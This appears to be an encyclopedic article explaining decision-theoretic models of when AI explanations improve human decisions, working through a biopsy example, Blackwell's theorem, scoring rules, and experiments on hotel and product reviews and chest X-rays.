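# Decision-theoretic models of when AI explanations improve human decisions

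## Decisions, signals and the value of information

Decision-theoretic models of AI explanations describe a person who must choose an action while unsure of the facts, with help from an AI system. The person might be a physician deciding on a biopsy or a moderator deciding whether a hotel review is fake. The help might be a prediction, a confidence score, or an explanation, such as a heatmap of the words that most influenced the prediction, a similar past case or a written reason. The models draw on statistics and economics, where researchers have long studied how much information is worth to a decision-maker. They measure that worth in the units used to score the decision, which gives an upper limit against which to compare people's results in experiments.

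In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis of experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found no significant difference in performance between people whose AI came with an explanation and people whose AI came without one. AI help raised performance over people working alone by 0.62 standard deviations with an explanation and 0.65 without. The analysis covers 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers, though later work sometimes mistakenly gives 370 as the number of studies.

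Two later analyses qualify the 2024 evidence. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, and found larger gains over unaided people where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). They treat this result as exploratory. Experiments with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways, and the team did not correct for the number of features it tested. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 older papers according to whether participants were told the right answer after each case. With this feedback, people with explanations tended to outperform the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.30 standard deviations, though the interval around that estimate includes zero. Without it, people with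 explanations fell short of the better of the two by 0.31 standard deviations. No experiment in the set varied the feedback, so this result is also a correlation.

Averages like these don't show whether the task left little room for any information to improve decisions, or whether useful information was available and people did not use it. Distinguishing these cases requires calculating the most that anyone could have gained, which requires an exact description of the task.

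### The parts of a decision problem

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) gives such a description for explanations, using the standard parts of decision theory. The *state*, s, is the relevant fact that the person does not know when choosing. The *actions*, a, are the options. The *utility*, u(a, s), is a number for how good action a is if the state is s. The *prior*, p(s), is the probability of each state before anyone has looked at the particular case.

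A *signal*, v, is anything the person observes before acting that may have a statistical relation to the state. Features of the case, an AI prediction, a confidence score and an explanation are all signals. A combination of signals is also a signal. The *joint distribution*, p(v, s), gives the probability of each pairing of signal and state. Summing it over all values of v gives the prior, p(s). The actions, state, utility and joint distribution together make up a *decision problem*.

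A task fits this framework if it has a true state and the person is uncertain about that state when choosing. This requirement is easy to meet, but many experiments leave part of the decision problem vague. Hullman's *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* gives the example of an auditor who must detect whether a language model's training data included toxic comments. This description covers many different tasks, depending on what the auditor sees, how the experimenter scores the answers and how common toxic training data is. The researcher specifies a single task by fixing a state (toxic or not), two actions (flag the model or leave it), a utility of 1 for a correct call and 0 for a wrong one, and a joint distribution over the state and what the auditor sees.

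Guo and colleagues give the example of a physician deciding whether a patient should have a biopsy. A biopsy has utility 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is absent. No biopsy has utility 0.5 either way. Suppose that 40% of such patients have the disease, and that a test comes back positive in 80% of diseased patients and 20% of healthy ones. Out of 100 patients, 40 have the disease, of whom 32 test positive and 8 negative. Of the 60 healthy patients, 12 test positive and 48 negative. Dividing 32, 8, 12 and 48 by 100 gives the joint distribution of disease status and test result.

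Scores affect the value of a signal only through the gap between the two actions within each state, so it does not matter that a missed disease and a healthy patient spared a needless procedure both score 0.5. Scoring a missed disease 0, a spared healthy patient 1 and any biopsy 0.5 would change the average scores but not the value of any signal below.

### Baseline, benchmark and the difference

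The upper bound on performance is that of a hypothetical *rational agent*, who knows the joint distribution, updates beliefs by Bayes' rule without effort and always takes the action with the highest expected utility.

Start with this agent knowing only the prior. The best available score is then

R(∅) = maxₐ Σₛ p(s) u(a, s),

which means: for each action, average its utility over the states, and keep the best average. This is the *no-signal baseline*. In the biopsy case, a biopsy for everyone scores 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.40 and a biopsy for no one scores 0.50. The baseline is 0.50.

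Now let the agent see the signal. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a new belief,

p(s | v) = p(v, s) / p(v),

where p(v) is the overall probability of seeing v. The agent picks the best action for that belief. Averaging the results over all the signals that might turn up gives the *rational benchmark*:

R(V) = Σᵥ p(v) · maxₐ Σₛ p(s | v) u(a, s).

The two formulas take the maximum at different points because an agent without a signal makes one choice for all patients, while an agent with a signal chooses after each result. Of the 44 patients who test positive, 32 have the disease, so the agent's belief that such a patient is ill rises from 0.40 to 32/44, or about 0.73. A biopsy then has an expected utility of 0.73, compared with 0.50 for no biopsy, so the agent does the biopsy. Of the 56 who test negative, 8 have the disease, so the belief falls to about 0.14 and the agent does no biopsy.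 The 44 biopsies yield 32 units of utility and the 56 patients without one yield 28, for a total of 60 units over 100 patients and a benchmark of 0.60.

The *value of information* of a signal is the benchmark minus the baseline:

Δ(V) = R(V) − R(∅).

The value of the test's information is therefore 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10. A perfect test would lead to a biopsy for all 40 diseased patients and none of the 60 healthy ones. That would score 40 + 30 = 70 units, or 0.70 per patient, so perfect information has a value of 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20, twice that of the imperfect test.

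In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) write the same quantity as a reduction in expected loss. They point out that it can never be negative, since the agent can ignore the signal and act on the prior. They also note that nobody can gain more than this over the baseline, on average, however they use the signal. A physician who sees the test result but orders a biopsy for only half of the patients who test positive, picked at random, scores 0.55. One who orders a biopsy for everybody scores 0.40, which is worse than acting on the prior without the test. A lucky physician may beat 0.60 over a few patients, but nobody who sees only the test result can beat it on average.

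The comparison is useful even before researchers recruit participants for an experiment. If the benchmark for all the information on the screen is barely above the baseline, even perfect use of that information would hardly show up in the results, and Hullman concludes that researchers should not evaluate explanations on that task. The baseline here is the score a well-informed agent could achieve from the prior alone. Some studies of reliance instead use the better of the person's and the AI's separate scores.

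In practice, researchers have to estimate the joint distribution from labelled cases, which is difficult when signals are rich. Every chest radiograph in a dataset is unique, so a naive estimate would match each image with its one recorded outcome, and the imaginary agent would appear to know every diagnosis with certainty. Guo and colleagues address this by grouping similar signals into clusters. They accept a clustering only if the agent scores about as well on held-out cases as on the cases used to make the estimate. The resulting benchmark estimates the best score the agent could achieve with the clustered signal. The full signal could in principle be worth more, because clustering discards the detail within each cluster.

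### Garbling and Blackwell's theorem

Suppose a faulty printer reverses one test result in four, at random and regardless of the patient, and the physician sees only the printout. A diseased patient now gets a positive printout with probability 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65, and a healthy one with probability 0.35. Out of 100 patients, 47 get a positive printout, and 26 of those have the disease. After a positive printout, the physician's belief that the patient has the disease is about 0.55, which is still high enough for a biopsy. The score is 26 units from these 47 patients plus 26.5 from the other 53, or 0.525 per patient. The printer's errors therefore reduce the value of the test from 0.10 to 0.025.

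The printout is a *garbling* of the test result: a signal that one can produce from another without knowing the state. Formally, W is a garbling of V if there are fixed probabilities γ(w | v) such that

p(w | s) = Σᵥ γ(w | v) p(v | s).

The key condition is that γ does not depend on s. The printer, for example, errs equally often for the sick and the healthy. Adding random noise to a signal garbles it, and so does dropping part of it or applying any fixed calculation to it. An explanation that software computes from the case features and the prediction is therefore a garbling of the two together, so it gives no new information to a rational agent who has both.

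In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell proved that W is a garbling of V if and only if V is worth at least as much as W in every decision problem. It is easy to see that a garbling can't be worth more than the original, because someone who sees V can randomly garble it to imitate W, and then do whatever they would have done on seeing W. The converse is harder to prove.

The *Blackwell order* ranks signals in this way, but it leaves many pairs unranked. Suppose 30% of healthy patients and no diseased patients have a certain blood marker. Out of 100 patients, 18 have the marker, and all 18 are healthy. Of the other 82, 40 have the disease, so the physician's belief that a patient without the marker is diseased should be 0.49. The table compares the marker with the test and with two faulty printers, first with the original utility of 0.5 for no biopsy and then with a utility of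 0.1. The lower utility would suit a disease so dangerous that a physician should order a biopsy on slight suspicion.

| Signal | Belief in disease after each result | Value if no biopsy scores 0.5 | Value if no biopsy scores 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect test | 1.00 or 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| The test | 0.73 or 0.14 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Test, one result in four reversed | 0.55 or 0.26 | 0.025 | 0 |
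| Test, two results in five reversed | 0.46 or 0.34 | 0 | 0 |
| Blood marker | 0.49 or 0.00 | 0 | 0.018 |

The test does better than the marker in one column and worse in the other, so neither is a garbling of the other, and which is more informative depends on the utilities. The perfect test, the test and the two faulty printouts, however, form a chain in which each is a garbling of the one above it, so no choice of utilities could reverse their order.

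### Proper scoring rules

Experimenters often want to know what people believe as well as which actions they choose, for instance what probability a physician gives to the disease after seeing an explanation. People may not report their real beliefs if the payment scheme rewards a false answer. A *scoring rule* pays a person according to the probability they report and the state that turns out to be true. It is *proper* if nobody can expect to earn more by reporting something other than their real belief.

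Any decision problem can take this form. Let the person report a probability p, let a machine carry out the action that would be best if p were correct, and pay the utility of that action:

û(p, s) = u(a*(p), s), where a*(p) is the best action at belief p.

In the biopsy case, the machine orders a biopsy for any report above 0.5, and the person then earns 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is absent. A report below 0.5 earns 0.5 whether or not the disease is present. The rule is proper because honestly reporting a belief q leads to the best action given q, while a false report leads either to the same action or to one that is no better given q. This argument doesn't depend on the details of the biopsy case, so it holds for every decision problem.

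However, the converted rule does not always reveal a person's exact belief. A physician who believes the probability of disease is 0.73 can report 0.99 and expect the same score, since both reports lead to a biopsy. An experimenter who wants the exact number needs a *strictly* proper rule, under which only the honest report maximizes the expected score. One example is the quadratic rule, which gives a score of 1 − (p − s)², where p is the reported probability and s is 1 for disease and 0 for health.

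The conversion also lets a researcher check Blackwell's order, even though the order covers infinitely many decision problems. For a state with two values, Guo and colleagues use a result by Hu and Wu that every proper scoring rule breaks down into simple ones, each with a single threshold belief at which the best action switches. If one signal does at least as well as another at every threshold between 0 and 1, it does at least as well in every decision problem. In the biopsy example, the threshold equals the utility of no biopsy, so the researcher compares the signals as that utility varies from 0 to 1. This helps when people disagree about the right utility. Physicians may weigh a missed diagnosis differently in a young patient and an old one, but an evaluator doesn't need to decide between these weightings if the same signal does best at every threshold.

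### Beliefs that change while the action stays the same

The blood marker has a value of zero in the column for the original utilities. For 18 patients in 100, it lowers the physician's belief from 0.40 to zero, a bigger shift than a negative test result ever produces, but the physician would not have ordered a biopsy for these patients anyway. For the other 82, the belief rises to 0.49, just under the threshold, so the physician still doesn't order one. In the benchmark formula, the same action is best after either result, so taking the maximum inside or outside the sum gives the same value, and R(V) equals R(∅). Any signal has a value of zero if the same action is best after every result, no matter how far the signal moves beliefs.

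The marker has value again if the physician must report a probability and is scored by the quadratic rule. The report is then the action, so every change in belief changes the action. Amin and colleagues show that under squared error, the value of a signal is the average amount by which it reduces the variance of the state. This is about 0.035 for the marker and 0.084 for the test. Under a logarithmic score, the value is the mutual information between signal and state, the standard measure of statistical dependence, which is above zero for any signal that shifts beliefs. With the same patients and the same explanation, an experiment that scores beliefs can therefore correctly find the explanation useful while one that scores biopsy decisions correctly finds no effect.

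Whether a signal has zero value also depends on what else the person can see. The printout with two results in five reversed has no value on its own, and neither does the marker. If the physician sees both, and the two are independent among the diseased and among the healthy, a patient with a positive printout and no marker has the disease with probability 0.55. This is above the threshold, so the physician orders a biopsy for these patients only, and the two signals together have a value of about 0.02.

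## Why an explanation adds nothing for a rational agent

Guo and colleagues prove that if software computes an explanation from things a rational agent can already see, the explanation can't add to the prediction the way the blood marker adds to the printout. Most common explanation methods, including heatmaps, work like this.

### The proposition and its proof

Write X for the features of the case, Ŷ for the AI's prediction and Z for the explanation. The features include all the model's inputs and perhaps other things that only the person can see, such as how ill a patient looks. The explanation method is a fixed procedure E, so Z = E(X, Ŷ). The version that Guo and colleagues published at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, gives the result as Proposition 1:

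R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ).

A rational agent who has the features and the prediction gets the same expected utility with or without the explanation. The proof shows that the signal with the explanation and the signal without it are garblings of each other, then applies Blackwell's theorem in both directions.

Start with an agent who has all three signals. Ignoring the explanation leaves the features and the prediction, with probabilities

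p(x, ŷ | s) = Σ_z p(x, ŷ, z | s).

Dropping part of a signal garbles it, so R(X, Ŷ, Z) is at least as large as R(X, Ŷ).

Now take an agent who has only the features and the prediction. This agent could run the procedure E and produce the explanation without help. In symbols,

p(x, ŷ, z | s) = p(z | x, ŷ) · p(x, ŷ | s),

where p(z | x, ŷ) is 1 if z = E(x, ŷ) and 0 for every other z. The state does not appear in p(z | x, ŷ), which is the condition for a garbling, so R(X, Ŷ) is at least as large as R(X, Ŷ, Z). The two benchmarks must therefore be equal. Since Blackwell's theorem covers every decision problem, they stay equal whatever utilities the researcher chooses.

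The same result follows from the agent's beliefs. Only one explanation z is possible given x and ŷ, so seeing it does not change the agent's belief about s: p(s | x, ŷ, z) = p(s | x, ŷ). The agent therefore takes the same action with or without the explanation.

Some explanation methods involve chance. LIME, which scores features by their influence on a prediction, tries out random variations of the case, so a second run can give slightly different scores. Such an explanation still adds nothing for a rational agent, because the probability p(z | x, ŷ), though spread over several possible explanations, doesn't depend on whether the patient is ill.

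A corollary extends the argument to the prediction. If the person sees all the model's inputs, then

R(X, Ŷ) = R(X),

because the prediction is itself a fixed calculation from those inputs. This holds however accurate the model is. A rational agent already makes the best forecast that anyone could make from the same features.

Together, the two results put the ceiling at R(X), with or without the AI. Hullman points out that the task sets this ceiling, so changing the explanation method does not move it. Neither a careful heatmap nor one that highlights words at random adds anything to the features. Guo and colleagues conclude that anyone who offers such an explanation is assuming that its readers fall short of the rational agent. All human readers do, because the rational agent never gets tired and reads a radiograph instantly.

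### What the argument assumes

The full argument, including the corollary, has four premises:

- The software computes the explanation only from the features and the prediction.
- The person sees every feature that the model used.
- The person knows how the signals relate to the state.
- Thinking is free, so the person can work out every consequence of what they see.

Even a rational agent may gain from an explanation that contains outside facts. Suppose the software looks up a patient's records at another hospital and adds that a scan there last month was clear. If neither the physician nor the model had that scan, the physician could not have calculated its result from the features and the prediction. The scan is a new signal, and its value depends on what it adds to the other signals.

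The same is true when the model uses inputs that the person never sees. Suppose the physician in the biopsy example sees only the test result and the model sees only the blood marker. The probability of disease is 0.49 without the marker and zero with it, so the model predicts "healthy" for every patient. Because the prediction never varies, it gives the physician no information, and the physician scores 0.60 with or without it. An explanation that reveals whether the marker was present would help. Of every 100 patients, 12 are healthy but test positive, and 3.6 of those 12 have the marker if the test and the marker are independent among the healthy. The physician can now spare them a biopsy, gaining 0.5 for each. This raises the score to 0.618, so the explanation is worth 0.018 to a rational agent who already has the prediction.

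A different kind of gain is possible when the person doesn't know how signals relate to outcomes. Suppose a physician is unsure which features go with the disease. A trained model's output is then more than a garbling of the features, because it also depends on thousands of past patients whose outcomes the physician never saw. If the model's risk score falls to almost zero whenever the marker is present, the physician may learn that the marker rules out the disease, and can apply that knowledge to later patients without the AI.

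Showing a similar past case as an explanation also adds nothing for an agent who knows the joint distribution, because the features determine the nearest match in a fixed database. But a physician who has treated only a few such patients may learn a good deal from another case and its outcome.

The assumption that thinking takes no effort resembles one in information theory, that the observer has unlimited computation. Under the data processing inequality, a calculation on X can't increase the information that X carries about the state. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) attributes the conflict between this rule and everyday experience to the assumption of unlimited computation. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a measure of information that accounts for the observer's limits, and shows that computation can create information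 in this sense.

For example, suppose a patient is ill exactly when two readings disagree, and each reading is high or low equally often, independently of the other. A nurse with time to look at only one reading learns nothing about whether the patient is ill. If software prints "the readings differ", the nurse knows the patient is ill, but someone who had already compared the readings would learn nothing from the printout. *Information, Processes and Games* (2016) notes more generally that whether a computation increases information depends on who is using it, and suggests that much of computation's usefulness lies in "getting rid of the hay-stack, leaving only the needle". The effort of thinking does not change the ceiling R(X), but it does raise the objection that a fair standard should take that effort into account.

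### Three imperfect agents

In the biopsy example, a physician can gain from an explanation that adds nothing for a rational agent. Suppose the laboratory returns the test result as a sheet of raw measurements that the physician can't interpret. The physician can then act only on the prior, so orders no biopsies and scores 0.50. Now suppose software reads the sheet and prints "positive" or "negative". The physician knows what those words imply about the disease, so orders a biopsy for the 44 patients in 100 who test positive and scores 0.60. A rational agent scores 0.60 from the sheet alone, and the printed word does not change that. The physician's gain of 0.10 is the whole value of the test's information, so better wording or design could not raise it further.

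Guo and colleagues describe three kinds of imperfect agent to show when an explanation can help. They assume these agents change a decision only in response to evidence they can weigh against their own *internal model*, their understanding of how features relate to outcomes.

The *misinformed agent* sees a garbled version of the features. A physician who misreads one sheet in four at random is in the same position as someone with the faulty printer, and scores 0.525. The printed word raises this physician's score to 0.60. An explanation can help such an agent only if its link to the state is easier to use than the link between the features and the state. The word "positive" meets that condition, but a chart of forty importance scores may be harder to read than the sheet it describes, in which case it would not help the physician.

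The *misoptimizing agent* has the right beliefs but doesn't reliably choose the best action. Guo and colleagues model this with a *softmax* rule, under which actions with higher expected utility are only more likely to be chosen. In the biopsy case,

P(biopsy) = e^U(biopsy) / (e^U(biopsy) + e^U(no biopsy)),

where U is the expected utility of the action given the test result. After a positive result the utilities are 0.73 and 0.50, and the physician orders a biopsy 56% of the time. After a negative result they are 0.14 and 0.50, and the physician still orders one 41% of the time. The score is 0.47, worse than never doing a biopsy at all.

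An explanation can help this agent judge whether the AI is right. Guo and colleagues give a formula in which the agent weights the AI's prediction by the probability that it is correct and gives the remaining weight to their own noisy choice. Suppose the AI predicts disease after a positive test, which is right with probability 0.73, and health after a negative test, which is right with probability 0.86. A physician who uses these weights orders a biopsy for 88% of patients who test positive and 6% of those who test negative, and scores 0.58.

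All of the improvement in this calculation comes from following the AI more often, and a table of the AI's accuracy would have supplied the same two weights. To add anything, a heatmap must give this physician a better way to find such weights. Guo and colleagues suggest comparing the features that the heatmap marks as important with those that the agent's internal model treats as important. A radiologist who knows where the prostate lies in a scan, and that tumours there look dark, can notice when the AI has relied on the wrong region. This helps only if the AI's predictions are more often correct when the heatmap agrees with the radiologist's own view.

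The *uninformed agent* does not know how the features or the AI's predictions relate to the state. It considers disease as likely as not whether the result is positive or negative, so biopsy and no biopsy have the same expected payoff, 0.5. A heatmap does not help because the agent has no internal model to compare it with. To help this agent, an explanation has to contain direct information about the state, for instance that 73 in 100 patients with this result have the disease.

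The test result still determines this figure, so the figure adds nothing for the rational agent. It gives the uninformed agent the missing piece of the joint distribution, though that agent also needs some reason to believe it. In her blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Hullman finds it ironic that researchers often leave measures of uncertainty out of explainable AI, since the probability that a prediction is correct informs people about the state directly.

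### Must an explanation let people check the answer?

In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) defend the simpler rule that explanations help people decide only to the extent that they let a person verify whether the AI's recommendation is correct. Their standard for success is complementary performance, in which the person and the AI together do better than either alone. They count savings in time or effort as improvements, as well as gains in accuracy.

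Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. The AI indicates whether there is a way through and highlights a path. Without the path, the person would have to trust the answer or solve the maze, but tracing the highlighted line takes only a few seconds and lets them save their effort for the mazes the AI got wrong. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, for which finding a solution can take exponentially long but checking one is quick.

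Even an inaccurate AI can be useful if people can check its answers. Fok and Weld imagine sorting images into 1,000 classes with an AI that is right 10% of the time, but whose explanations always show whether its answer is right. A person who is 80% accurate alone accepts the correct answers and classifies the remaining images unaided, for an accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%. Someone who is 50% accurate alone reaches 55%.

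Few explanations are as easy to check as a highlighted path through a maze. Even that path can only confirm that a solution exists, since a path that runs through a wall doesn't rule out another one. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, Fok and Weld expect that showing a path to the recommended exit would not help, but showing the shortest paths to all three would. When the task is to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, nothing on the screen can verify the answer.

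A heatmap sometimes shows that an AI's reasoning is clearly flawed, as when a lung cancer diagnosis rests on a mark outside the lung. More often, according to Fok and Weld, when an AI is wrong it has relied on something plausible. An AI can also be right for a bad reason, and a person who notices may reject the correct answer or have to solve the case from scratch.

Fok and Weld support the rule with a table of 29 results from earlier studies. In 21, the explanation did not allow checking and the team did not achieve complementary performance. In three, the team achieved it without a checkable explanation, but also achieved it when shown only the AI's recommendation and confidence. In the remaining five, the explanation allowed checking and the team beat both the person and the AI. The split is striking, but they decided which explanations were checkable after the results were public. Two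 of the five successes also used interactive systems, which may have helped in other ways.

Guo and colleagues reply that explanations containing no direct information about the state can still help people. Whether an explanation helps depends on how well a person's internal model fits what the explanation shows, and on how that person departs from rational behaviour. On this account, the demand for verifiability applies to the uninformed agent but not to the other two.

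The printed word raises the score of the physician with the unreadable test sheet to 0.60, even though the physician checks nothing. But software that ordered a biopsy after every positive test would also score 0.60 by itself. Because the physician only matches the software, the case neither supports nor refutes a claim about complementary performance, which requires beating the software.

The printer that reverses two results in five provides a stronger counterexample. Suppose the physician can see the blood marker but can't read the printout, while the software reads the printout but doesn't have the marker. The software recommends against a biopsy for every patient, because the probability of disease given the printout never exceeds 0.46. The software and the physician each score 0.50 alone, and the constant recommendation doesn't help the physician. If an explanation shows whether the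 printout was positive, the physician can combine the two signals and the score rises to 0.52, so the explanation produces complementary performance. Yet the physician has not verified anything in the ordinary sense, since the advice against a biopsy is still correct for 45% of the patients for whom the physician overrules it.

Fok and Weld could answer that they treat verification as a matter of degree, and that the explanation did change how likely the recommendation was to be right. This would save the rule, but if every useful shift in probability counts as partial verification, the rule means little more than that explanations help when they help people judge the answer.

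The reply also has a weakness, because it takes verifiability to mean direct information about the state. The highlighted path is calculated from a maze that the person can already see, so for a rational agent it is as redundant as any heatmap. It helps people because tracing a path is easier than finding one. Fok and Weld say that checking the path also requires knowing what counts as a valid one, which the uninformed agent doesn't know. The typical person they describe is closer to the misoptimizing agent, who uses an explanation to estimate whether the AI is right.

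The reply therefore refutes the strict rule that people must be able to confirm the answer, because Guo and colleagues show that an explanation nobody can check could still improve on a bare recommendation. But it does not overturn the experimental pattern. None of the 24 results that Fok and Weld classed as uncheckable clearly shows an explanation helping a team outperform both the person and the AI when the recommendation and confidence alone would not have done so.

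## Three measures of what an explanation is worth

If software computes an explanation from features a rational agent can already see, the explanation doesn't change the agent's score. A researcher therefore can't decide which explanations are worth testing on people by comparing the agent's scores with and without them. Guo and colleagues make three other comparisons. The *theoretic value* is the most that information about individual cases could improve the score on a given task. The *human-complementary value* is the part of that gain that people's own decisions don't already capture. The *behavioural value* is the change in people's average score when they see the explanation.

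### The formulas

As before, X stands for the features and Z for the explanation. Let H be the decisions people make given the features and the AI's prediction but no explanation. Let B₁ and B₀ be their average utility with and without the explanation.

| Measure | Total | Independent part | Contextual part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretic value | R(X) − R(∅) | R(Z) − R(∅) | R(X) − R(Z) |
| Human-complementary value | R(X) − R(H) | R(H, Z) − R(H) | R(X) − R(H, Z) |
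| Behavioural value | B₁ − B₀ | | |

The *independent part* is how much a rational agent could gain from the explanation without seeing the features. The *contextual part* is how much more the agent could gain by also seeing the features.

Suppose the features are the test result and the blood marker from the biopsy example. A rational agent who sees both features scores 0.618, and one who sees neither scores 0.50, so the theoretic value is 0.118. The explanation is the test result, printed as "positive" or "negative". An agent who sees only this word scores 0.60. The independent part is therefore 0.10, and the remaining 0.018 is the contextual part, which comes from the marker.

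Suppose the physician who misreads one test sheet in four also ignores both the marker and the AI's prediction. A rational agent who saw only this physician's decisions would score 0.525, so the human-complementary value is 0.618 − 0.525 = 0.093. If the agent also saw the printed word, it would score 0.60, so the independent part is 0.075 and the contextual part is the remaining 0.018. If the physician then acts on the printed word, the behavioural value is also 0.075.

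The theoretic value does not depend on the explanation, because Z does not appear in its formula. A more informative heatmap only moves some of the value from the contextual part to the independent part. Guo and colleagues see this as an advantage, because it makes researchers check the task before they argue about explanation methods. In her blog post, Hullman recommends calculating the theoretic value first and the human-complementary value second, and running the experiment only if both are high.

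The formula for the human-complementary value assumes that people know nothing relevant beyond X. This may be false if a physician has also talked to the patient. Guo and colleagues suggest checking whether the recorded decisions improve the agent's score when the agent already has the features. If they do, the upper bound should be R(X, H) instead of R(X).

The human-complementary value depends on the information in people's decisions, not on how good those decisions are. A physician might read every test sheet correctly but have the meaning of the results backwards, and so order a biopsy for the 56 patients in 100 who test negative. This physician would score only 0.30. But a rational agent who saw these decisions would do the opposite and score 0.60, so the human-complementary value is 0.018. An explanation that corrected the mistake would double the physician's score. When the human-complementary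 value is low, people have little to gain from new information, but they may still gain a lot by making better use of the information they have.

The behavioural value can also exceed the theoretic value, as it does for the same physician, whose score rises by 0.30 when the mistake is corrected, although the theoretic value is only 0.118. This can happen only when people initially score below the no-signal baseline, which is 0.50 here. Guo and colleagues regard such a result as a sign of a badly designed task, since telling people the prior might have helped them without any explanation.

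The behavioural value can be negative, unlike the value of information for a rational agent. For example, a confusing heatmap might lead a physician who was acting correctly on the test result to cancel half the biopsies at random. The score would then fall from 0.60 to 0.55, giving a behavioural value of −0.05.

### Estimating the benchmark

Researchers can measure the behavioural value by randomly assigning who sees the explanation. They often also need a statistical model to adjust for case order and differences between participants. The other two values require an estimate of the joint distribution. For images and text, making this estimate means grouping similar signals into clusters. Clusters that are too small make the signals look more useful than they are.

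Suppose a researcher has radiographs that contain no information about a disease that 40% of patients have. Without grouping, the imaginary agent scores 0.70, the score for perfect information. Grouping the images in random pairs only reduces the problem. In 16% of pairs both patients are ill, so the agent orders biopsies for them and scores 1. In all other pairs it can score at most 0.5. The average is 0.58, which makes the useless images appear to be worth 0.08. On new patients, the same rule still orders biopsies in 16% of cases, but only 40% of those patients are ill. Its score drops to 0.484, which shows that the rule was overfitted.

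Guo and colleagues use this kind of gap to choose how finely to group the signals. They randomly split the labelled cases into a training set and a test set, and cluster the explanations. They then cluster the features separately within each combination of explanation cluster and AI prediction. A case's feature cluster therefore determines its explanation cluster and prediction, so both remain garblings of the features.

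For each clustering, they estimate the probability of each state from the training set and calculate how the agent would score on the training and test sets. They discard a clustering if its training score exceeds its test score by 0.01 or more. From the rest, they keep the one with the highest score on all the cases combined. This limits overfitting but doesn't prevent it, because they pick the best of many candidates using a score that includes the training cases.

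Guo and colleagues point out that if the agent sees clusters while participants see the original images, the agent's score is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound on what participants could achieve. They recommend showing participants the clustered signals, but this isn't possible for experiments that other researchers have already run. For those experiments, the benchmark only estimates how much people could achieve.

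### When the right utilities are uncertain

To handle disagreement about the utilities, Guo and colleagues use *V-shaped scoring rules*, the same single-threshold rules that let a researcher check Blackwell's order. For a reported probability p, a state s of 0 or 1 and a threshold μ no higher than 0.5, the score is

½ + ½ · (s − μ) / (1 − μ) if p is above μ,

½ − ½ · (s − μ) / (1 − μ) if p is at or below μ.

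For thresholds above 0.5, the two states swap roles. A person who honestly reports a belief q expects to score ½ + ½ · |q − μ| / (1 − μ). The graph of this expected score against q is a V with its lowest point at the threshold, where the person is indifferent between the two actions.

At μ = 0.5, this rule scores accuracy. The test in the biopsy example raises accuracy from 60% to 80%, so its value is 0.20. The value is 0.24 at a threshold of 0.4, 0.13 at 0.3, and zero at 0.1, because the test never changes the action there.

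Guo and colleagues define a *robust* theoretic value as the lowest value over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Under this definition, the robust value is zero for every signal, because nothing can change the best action of someone whose threshold is 0 or 1. The measure is informative only if the researcher restricts it to thresholds that decision-makers could plausibly have. If physicians' thresholds lie between 0.3 and 0.5, for example, the test has a robust value of 0.13.

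### An illustration with chest X-rays

Guo and colleagues illustrate the first two measures with chest radiographs and patient records from two hospital datasets, MIMIC-CXR and MIMIC-IV. The state is whether the patient has cardiac dysfunction, which they infer from blood tests using cutoffs in medical guidelines. For demonstration, they use the utilities from the biopsy example. The theoretic value is about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the no-signal baseline, so the task leaves room for an explanation to help.

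They then trained a model to predict the condition from the radiographs and generated four kinds of explanation. Two were heatmaps, made with LIME and a similar method, SHAP. The other two were similar past cases, one where the model made the same prediction and one where it made the opposite prediction. The past cases had larger independent values than the heatmaps, but all four explanations fell far short of the total of 0.12, so each left out most of the useful information in the radiographs.

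The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, so the recorded decisions contained almost no useful information about the condition. But Guo and colleagues simulated these decisions by applying a rule-based classifier to findings in the written radiology reports, such as an enlarged heart. The result describes their rules and may not hold for radiologists, who could know much more than the rules capture. Nobody made decisions with the explanations, so the illustration gives no estimate of behavioural value.

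### Hotel reviews and product reviews

Two older experiments provide behavioural values for real people. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and paid online workers wrote the fake ones. Each condition had 80 participants, and each participant judged 20 reviews from a set of 320. The AI, a simple classifier that assigns a weight to each word, was 87% accurate on this set.

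People who saw only the reviews were 51.1% accurate, about as good as guessing. Adding the AI's label raised accuracy to 61.9%. Accuracy was 69.7% with the label and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake, and 72.5% with the label and a heatmap of the ten words with the largest weights. Lai and Tan also tested a heatmap that highlighted ten random words.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, were mainly concerned that earlier studies had used AIs much more accurate than people. In those studies, explanations brought people closer to the AI's accuracy, but the AI alone would have done better. The researchers therefore looked for tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. In two of these, participants decided whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative.

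Bansal and colleagues chose 50 reviews for each task so that the AI was right on 84%. People working alone on the beer reviews were 82% accurate. About 100 people took part in each condition, and they learned the right answer after every review. The comparison group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. The other groups also saw one of four explanations:

- highlighted words that supported the AI's answer
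- highlighted words for both possible answers
- an adaptive version, which highlighted words for both answers only when the AI's confidence was low
- an adaptive version in which a person had chosen the highlighted phrases

On the beer reviews, people who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were 89% accurate, and people who also saw the words supporting its answer were 88% accurate. Bansal and colleagues found no significant improvement from any explanation. Explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the effects roughly cancelled out.

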